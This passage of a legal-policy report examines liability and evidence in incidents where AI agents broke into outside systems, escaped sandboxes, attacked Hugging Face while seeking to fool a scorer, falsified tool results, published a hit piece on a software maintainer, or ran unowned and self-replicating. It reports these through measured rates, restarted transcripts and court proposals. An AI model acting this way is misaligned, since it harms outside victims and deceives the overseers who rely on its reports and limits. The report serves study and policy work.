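Anthropic investigated its own break-ins in this way. It built a simulated hacking exercise, set on what looked like the real internet, that the model could solve only by going outside its permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or publishing a malicious package, in 82% of 150 runs. The table compares it with other models and adds two simulations, one of ordinary coding tasks that the model couldn't finish inside its sandbox and one of the Hugging Face attack.

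| Claude model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape during coding tasks | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant trained to cheat on tasks | Not given | Not given | 38% |

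These rates are good evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour, so its attack through the Python registry was probably not a fluke. They don't show why it acted as it did on that occasion. A low rate doesn't rule out an attack either, since Opus 4.7 scored only 22% but attacked a real company in four separate runs. Anthropic also warns that the rates are probably too high, because another AI ran the simulation and tried to provoke misbehaviour. In every case where a model concluded that its surroundings were fake and then took a severely harmful action, the surroundings were fake.

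Anthropic got better evidence of cause by restarting the original transcripts at chosen points and changing one thing at a time. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company's site in 69% of unedited restarts. Adding a record showing that the company was years old barely changed the rate, to 67%. A banner on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. Statements about permission affected the model's actions much more than evidence that the company was real.

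Some American courts use rates to decide what caused one person's illness, mostly in cases about drugs and chemicals. If harm occurs at rate *p* without a precaution and at rate *q* with it, the chance that the precaution would have prevented a particular harm is (*p* − *q*) ÷ *p*. The formula assumes that the precaution never causes harm and that the experiment resembles the original event. For the banner, it gives (69 − 23) ÷ 69, or about 67%, which would satisfy the civil standard of proof. The victim still wouldn't be to blame, because a company has no general duty to put up warnings for Anthropic's agents.

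The operator's note looks worse for Anthropic because none of the original instructions said which systems the model could attack, so a claimant could argue that one sentence would have prevented the break-in. But in other restarts, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it had just read a reminder of its permitted targets, and only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. Opus 4.7 took more than 1,800 actions before it found the real company, and an instruction at the start might have had little effect by then.

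Restarting a transcript can also weaken a company's defence. Anthropic's research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, which suggested that it would leave real targets alone. When Anthropic restarted the transcript from that point, the model backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in the other runs, but the result shows that nobody should have relied on it to stop.

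None of this is possible without access to the model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't question it. That was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it left them with only written records of the year's most serious incident.

### Which human decisions mattered

Those records still show a good deal about what led to the attack. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the hacking test's targets can't be broken into in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and that this search led them to the package server and the message board.

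According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours by working out how to calculate the secret codes that counted as proof of success. Their reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject codes obtained improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents could have submitted the codes and finished, but they spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

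The investigators also had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Many had several motives. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

Impossible tasks, a shared server and a mistaken belief about scoring may all have been necessary for the attack. OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July was also necessary, because the attacking agents came from runs it launched afterwards. A court could establish this from the dates alone, without deciding what any agent believed.

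OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but this doesn't explain what in their training made them depart from their instructions. The terms of the outside investigation excluded that question.

Anthropic has published more about a decision made during the training of Mythos 5. It produced two versions, only one of which had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. Staff found the version without this practice much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic later took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the new version had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

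Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it found no single root cause. The hinge supplier would want evidence like this against the developer of the purchasing agent's model, because it identifies an alternative training choice and measures its effect. In its defence, Anthropic can still point to its tests at the time, which showed only a small difference between the two versions, within the normal variation between training runs.

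### Is a chain of thought evidence of intent?

Some of the agents' reasoning seems to admit wrongdoing. One agent that attacked Hugging Face wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A prosecutor trying to prove mens rea would be tempted to treat that as knowledge of wrongdoing. Wijk and colleagues found similar statements across several runs, and none in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

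Anthropic's experience shows the risk of taking a model's written statements at face value. In its July account of the break-ins, Anthropic relied on Claude's statements that the targets were simulated. It later admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from those statements alone.

In one of several tests of the explanation, the company showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the attack in isolation. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original chain of thought, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The longer it pursued its plan, the less willing it was to admit that it might be causing real harm.

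Mythos 5's answers also depended on how private the exchange seemed. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question was described as a private note. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the real company's system, but when asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. Lawyers for either side could probably get the answer they wanted by choosing their questions.

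Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of those the tools picked up a signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence because the tools sometimes produce made-up explanations.

A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of what information an agent had than of what it believed. It can also show what a company knew, if staff read it at the time. An engineer who saw an agent describe its own conduct as unauthorised and let it continue would struggle to claim ignorance.

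### False entries in the record

Some of the record is untrue. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool results that agents had falsified. These falsifications were small, obvious tests, apparently meant to lead to a way of deceiving the scorer rather than people. The investigators couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones.

Other errors were accidental. On 13 July, for example, an agent posted a message under another agent's name. Agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, much as Audita would require, and at least 19 of them published keys for checking the signatures. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

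Hugging Face had similar trouble. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, says the company's log of the attack was mixed with agents' monologues and with test code that looked like real malware. Staff couldn't tell the test code from real malware, so the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Signing the log entries wouldn't have helped, since a signed entry can still be false. Investigators can learn more by comparing an agent's account with records it couldn't change, such as logs kept by another company.

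Investigators also have to be careful about their own tools. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents made mistakes that took some time to catch, and they often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One summarised an attacker's malicious code change without making clear that the attacker had given it a misleadingly innocent description. The investigators saw no sign that their agents were lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

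### Putting the evidence before a court

In American federal courts, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. Since the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993, judges have considered whether anyone has tested the method, how often it produces errors, whether other experts have reviewed it and whether they accept it.

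Anthropic's restarts would do fairly well on testing, since another expert with access to the model could repeat them. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic couldn't check them all by hand. Audita's error rates are known, but only from simulations. A language model's opinion about who was at fault should do worst, because language models have a record of blaming someone for accidents that were nobody's fault.

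A party might try to avoid these requirements by submitting an AI's analysis without calling an expert. A draft rule that the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025 would apply the same reliability test to such machine-generated evidence. Hearsay rules restrict statements that people make outside court, but American courts have generally not applied them to output that a machine produces on its own. Jurors might therefore read an apparent confession in an agent's chain of thought, even though nobody can cross-examine the agent.

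Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a more structured way to use evidence about an agent's behaviour. A court would examine three features of the system, each standing in for something the law normally looks for in a person:

- how the agent pursues goals, in place of intent;
- how it predicts the results of its actions, in place of foresight;
- what safeguards it has, in place of a standard of care.

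An expert would then use these findings to diagram how the developer, the deployer, the user and any AI agents affected one another, and the court would use the diagram to trace and divide responsibility among the people and companies. The agent would not become a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang compare the idea to Roman law, which held slave owners liable for their slaves' business dealings to an extent that depended on what the owners had authorised.

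Evidence about safeguards is the most useful of the three because it leads directly to human choices. At OpenAI, it would cover the missing filters, the shared server and the response to earlier warnings. Goal-directed behaviour is a poor substitute for intent, because an agent's persistence doesn't show what anyone at the company wanted. Mukherjee and Chang apply their method to five real cases, including a self-driving car collision. Case studies can show how the method works, but a judge would also want to know whether two experts given the same records would draw the same diagram.

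### How jurors might assign the cause

Jurors have their own ideas about causation, and judges often tell them to use common sense. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about a hypothetical theft in which a user told an AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 on average and the user's at 42, and they also blamed the AI more than the user.

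The result changed when the user told the AI to hack the accounts. Participants then rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62. In another version, an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the banks. Participants rated that person at 92 and the AI at 25. They seem to have treated people as more responsible than machines for the same decision.

Carro and Lagnado then added a developer that had failed to test the AI for security risks. Participants rated the developer's causal role about as highly as the AI's. The user's rating fell, but the AI's barely changed. This is encouraging for anyone suing a developer, because people who put much of the blame on the AI still held the developer responsible.

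How an expert describes the system may affect judgments of cause as much as the facts do. In another study, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The events were otherwise the same, but the user's average causal rating fell from 51 to 25. A diagram like the one Mukherjee and Chang propose could have a similar effect, since it divides an incident among many people and machines.

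The participants answered an online questionnaire about a short story. They heard no opposing lawyers, received no instructions from a judge and didn't discuss the case with one another, so real jurors might be less easily swayed. A furniture maker's lawyer would still have good reason to show the jury a diagram with as many boxes as possible. The supplier's lawyer could answer with a simpler one, or ask the judge to exclude the diagram as misleading.

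## What can be done when no owner is found

Lawyers can argue over who caused an outage only after someone finds a defendant. Suppose the requests that brought down the hinge supplier's website came from a downloaded model running on a rented server under a false name. Because the model was downloaded, no model host has logs of its use to search for a canary. The agent carries no identifier, and the person who started it may have lost interest months ago.

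### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent looked him up online and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent used OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no central company could switch it off.

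At first nobody claimed the agent. With a reader's help, Shambaugh used public GitHub records to reconstruct its activity. It had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, according to The Shamblog. This pattern suggests that a machine was at work but doesn't identify its owner. Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward and to prove ownership by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts.

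Six days after the attack, somebody came forward anonymously. The person could post to the agent's blog and supplied a configuration file that matched the agent's copy, which is good evidence that they controlled the agent. They said they usually sent it messages of five to ten words and hadn't read the attack before it appeared. They had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

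None of this establishes who the person is, and nobody has publicly named them since. Shambaugh found clues to their location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. In The Shamblog, he estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that its operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

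### How many agents have no known owner

Nobody has counted the AI agents that have no operator. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found that OpenClaw installations visible on the internet rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week in January 2026. By 12 February, researchers had found more than 135,000 (Constantinescu, 2026, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*). But these figures count exposed installations, most of which presumably belong to somebody who knows they are there.

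Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers better clues. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 106,916 X accounts that people had linked to their agents, and 71.1% had a default profile picture and no bio. Outsiders could learn almost nothing about these owners, although X might have their email addresses or phone numbers. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), 75.4% of 629 accounts first classed as autonomous did not post again in the later period. Many were probably abandoned experiments, but these agents may also have stopped running.

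Registries can greatly overstate the number of working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied a registry on public blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. It classified 49.5% of registrations as empty, 47.0% as templates that hardly anyone revisited, and 0.9% as genuine.

An agent that earns enough to cover its own costs is the hardest to stop. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for an agent to survive without a sponsor. It must expect to earn at least as much as it spends on models, tools, servers, fees and failed attempts, and it must start new copies faster than people shut them down. The paper cites an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running that model for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32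 for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, but they suggest that a simple business could come close to breaking even.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no agent that met all their conditions and could also adapt its own methods. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still described a full escape by an AI system as hypothetical. An agent can also steal computing resources it can't pay for. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a malicious agent that looked for other people's exposed models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. In such a case, following the computing bills would lead investigators to another victim.

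Sometimes the owner is identified later. In May 2026, malicious packages flooded the software repository RubyGems. OpenAI confirmed only in September that its agents were responsible, according to *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems* (Johnson, 2026). On this evidence, many agents have owners outsiders can't name, but few, if any, have no owner at all.

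### Stopping an agent through the companies it depends on

Even an agent with no model host needs a computer and a network connection, and usually accounts and money. The companies that supply these can often stop it without knowing who owns it. For example, a hosting company doesn't need a court order to suspend a server that breaks its terms of service.

Finding the owner takes more legal work. This table gives the usual position in the United States. A stablecoin is a digital coin that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar.

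| Company | What it may know | How it can stop the agent | Usual order for its records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Customer's name, payments, login addresses and stored files | Suspend the server | Subpoena for basic details, warrant for files |
| Bank or cryptocurrency exchange | Verified identity, linked accounts and transfers | Freeze the account | Subpoena |
| Stablecoin issuer | Who bought coins from it or redeemed them | Freeze the coins in a wallet | Subpoena |
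| Domain registrar | Name and contact details behind a web address | Suspend the address | Subpoena |
| Network provider | Which subscriber used a network address at a given time | Disconnect the subscriber | Subpoena, or a court order for a cable company in a civil case |

Police can require a hosting company to preserve its records for 90 days, and can extend that period once. If the customer's name turns out to be false, the IP addresses used to log in may lead to a network provider, and the payments may lead to a bank. Police may get no further if the customer paid with a stolen credit card or from a cryptocurrency wallet whose owner no exchange has ever verified.

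The hinge supplier has fewer options because it can't get a warrant. It can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge for permission to subpoena the host for the customer's name, but federal law generally stops the host from giving a private claimant the stored files. If Shambaugh sued for libel in California, he would also have to produce evidence of libel before a judge would unmask the author, because courts protect anonymous speech. Courts have not settled whether that protection covers a post that no person wrote or read before it was published.

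Since April 2024, domain registrars' contracts with ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, have required them to act on good evidence of phishing, malicious software or networks of hijacked computers. That requirement wouldn't cover an insulting blog post or a flood of hinge orders.

Network providers can cut off a host that ignores complaints. In November 2008, two of them disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled much of the world's spam. Global spam fell by more than half almost at once, then recovered over the following months as the spammers moved elsewhere. An agent that can copy itself could move much faster. If hosts shut down ten copies a day and the agent starts twelve, the number of copies keeps growing, so the hosts would need to share what they know about the agent.

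Courts have also helped to stop software whose controllers nobody could name. In April 2011 the Justice Department sued thirteen unidentified people over Coreflood, a program that stole financial data from hundreds of thousands of computers. A judge let the government replace the program's control servers and send infected machines a command to stop the program. This worked because Coreflood regularly contacted those servers for instructions. The same method might not stop an agent with its own copy of a model, because it may never need instructions from a server.

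### When the records are in several countries

An agent might rent a server in Germany, use an American web address and keep its money on an exchange in Singapore. Police who need evidence from another country traditionally ask its government to obtain it for them. A 2013 review for the White House found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests, by which time a host might have deleted its logs.

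Two newer laws are faster. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American order covers data that a provider subject to US jurisdiction controls, even if it is stored abroad. Since August 2026, an authority in one EU country has been able to order a provider in another to hand over data directly, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Neither law helps much with a host in a country that refuses to cooperate, or with a model running on somebody's own computer there.

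### Seizing property that nobody claims

American prosecutors can bring a civil forfeiture case against property, such as money seized from an agent's wallet, instead of against a person. They must notify anyone they know to have an interest in the money, and can publish a notice on a government website for 30 days. People who haven't received their own notice have 60 days from the first day of publication to make a claim. If nobody claims the money, a judge can award it to the government by default. Otherwise, the government has to show that the money probably came from a crime or was used to commit one.

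The federal hacking law allows forfeiture of both kinds of property, but it requires an offence, and there may not be one if nobody intended a break-in. Forfeiture is therefore more useful against a criminal in hiding than against an experiment that keeps running after its owner is gone.

The government could take a wallet's contents, a computer, a web address or unused credit with a hosting company, but seizing one copy of a model wouldn't affect the others. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that create their own wallet keys inside a sealed part of a processor, where not even the deployer can read them. The government could win ownership of such a wallet and still be unable to spend from it. If the wallet held stablecoins, their issuer could freeze them, but bitcoin has no issuer that could do this. Anyone can revive an agent that has run out of money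 by topping up its wallet, even decades later.

In some cases the law already puts someone in charge. When an American company goes into liquidation, a bankruptcy trustee takes control of its property, which would include the bankrupt furniture maker's prepaid account. The supplier could ask the trustee to shut the hinge agent down.

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) proposes using property law to assign new owners to untraceable agents. If an agent is on a company's private servers, Fagan would normally give it to that company, much as the law gives a calf to the owner of the cow. If it is on a public cloud, the first person to gain control of it would own it, as with a wild animal. Governments or charities could pay bounties for capturing harmful agents. Fagan sees no advantage in simply declaring that ownerless agents belong to the state, because that gives the state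 no control over them.

A bounty might well attract skilled people, but current hacking laws would make some captures illegal, as Fagan acknowledges. The proposal also does more to prevent future harm than to pay for past harm. Few people would capture an agent if they had to pay everyone it had already injured.

### Who pays the victim

Forfeited money goes to the government, although the Justice Department can pass it on to victims of the crime. That takes time, and the wallet may be empty. There are three main ways to make money available in advance.

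Compulsory insurance works for cars because a number plate can be traced to a policy. If the law required every deployer to insure its agents, the hinge supplier could claim from the furniture maker's insurer even if the furniture maker had gone bankrupt. The insurer would also have a reason to ask for a cap on repeat orders. But someone who runs an agent under a false name probably won't buy a policy, and insurers may not want to cover agents. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI.

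A business can take a deposit from an agent without knowing who deployed it. The supplier's website could require each unknown agent to deposit $500 before ordering, and keep the money if the agent caused damage. This would cover a small loss, but not $45,000 in damage over a weekend. A deposit also protects only people who deal with the agent willingly, and nobody had asked MJ Rathbun for one before it wrote about Shambaugh.

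*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) suggests that agents without assets could pledge their reputations instead. An agent that defaulted would lose part of a public score and get less work. That might deter defaults by an agent that depends on repeat customers, but lowering its score wouldn't compensate anyone it had harmed, and a deployer could start again with a new agent.

A compensation fund can pay victims when there is no insurance or deposit to draw on. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured and untraced drivers, using contributions from every motor insurer. When the driver is untraced, it normally pays for damaged property only if the accident also caused a significant injury, because otherwise anyone could falsely blame damage to their car on an unknown driver. Applying the same rule to AI agents would exclude most of the harm they have done so far, which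 is to data, business and reputations.

The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is a better model for the supplier. Congress financed it largely through a tax on each barrel of oil. It can pay to clean up a spill when nobody knows which ship was responsible, and it also covers some lost profits.

### How a levy might work

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a country's fund accepts 2,000 claims a year for harm by untraced agents and pays an average of $20,000 on each, or $40 million in total. Administration costs another $4 million, and the fund saves $6 million for bad years, so it needs $50 million a year. If customers in that country spend $20 billion a year on hosted models, the levy has to be 0.25%. A furniture maker that spends $2,000 a year on its agent would pay $5.

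If victims bore the first 10% of each loss and the fund paid no more than $100,000 per claim, the supplier would recover $40,500 of its $45,000 loss. The fund would also need a limit per incident, because a single incident causing $1 billion of damage would use up twenty years of levies.

The levy is cheap in this example, but the wrong people pay it. It falls on customers of hosted models, who are relatively easy to trace, while people who run downloaded models at home pay nothing. Law-abiding motorists likewise pay for hit-and-run drivers. Extending the levy to rented computing would bring in some of the people who run their own models. Charging a host more when investigators later trace claims to its customers would give it a reason to check who those customers are.

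Claimants would also have to show that an AI agent caused the loss. Even Shambaugh, who studied his attacker closely, left a 5% chance that it was a person. Legislators could remove this requirement by having the fund cover all harm by untraced online attackers, but it would then pay for much of ordinary cybercrime.

### Making the agent a legal person

Another option is to make the agent itself legally responsible. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and defend a lawsuit, and some people would give AI agents a version of that status. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider such a status for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission didn't propose it. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

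In the most ambitious proposal, Xu wants agents to have their own identities and wallets and to trade with people as "economic peers". Agents already do useful work, but a human has to hold the bank account and sign the contract, which Xu argues becomes impractical when millions of agents make payments worth fractions of a cent. Software would hold each payment until the agent had delivered, so the customer wouldn't need to sue. This would protect a customer who hired the agent, but not a stranger whose website it takes offline.

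*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) argues from causation that whoever can accept or refuse a request is responsible for that choice. If tracing an agent's own decisions to a human becomes impractical, responsibility can therefore extend to the agent. The law might come to treat agents first as objects, then as minors and eventually as responsible individuals. But Burgess also holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible, so the theory doesn't excuse an owner who can be found.

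Qu and colleagues make a narrower, practical argument for considering a limited form of personhood, which is that a court needs a stable target for its orders after the people behind an agent have gone. Victims could sue the agent, courts could fine it, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond, but it would not gain human rights.

An agent with no assets can't pay its victims, even if the law treats it as a person. Supporters of legal personhood can reply that the law would grant it only to agents with insurance or a bond. That would protect victims, but the protection would come mostly from the insurance or bond. Legislators could require the same insurance from deployers without creating a new kind of person, and an anonymous deployer could ignore either rule.

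Opponents also fear that owners would use their agents to avoid liability. A business could give its riskiest work to an agent holding $1,000 and abandon it when it caused a million dollars of damage. Qu and colleagues recognise this danger and would let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds, while also holding liable anyone who materially helped to deploy it or profited from it. Courts already do something similar when they make shareholders pay for the misuse of a company, but only after somebody has identified the shareholders.

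Legal personhood for agents wouldn't solve that problem. Fagan points out that an agent with legal status could create untraceable agents of its own and secretly collect their earnings. Requiring a human owner may not solve it either. In a fictional exercise set in 2035, Hu and Fangting imagine a rule that every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. The agent in their scenario complies by buying identity credentials and hiring people to pass the biometric checks. The register then lists a verified owner, but nobody can arrange to meet that owner.

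Maritime law has an older device that could provide much of what Qu and colleagues want. A person with certain claims against a ship can sue the ship itself, have a court arrest it and be paid from its sale, even if the owner never appears. A similar claim against an agent's wallet would let victims claim the money directly, without waiting for prosecutors to prove a crime. This would help only if the agent had earned something and somebody could freeze the wallet before the agent moved the money.
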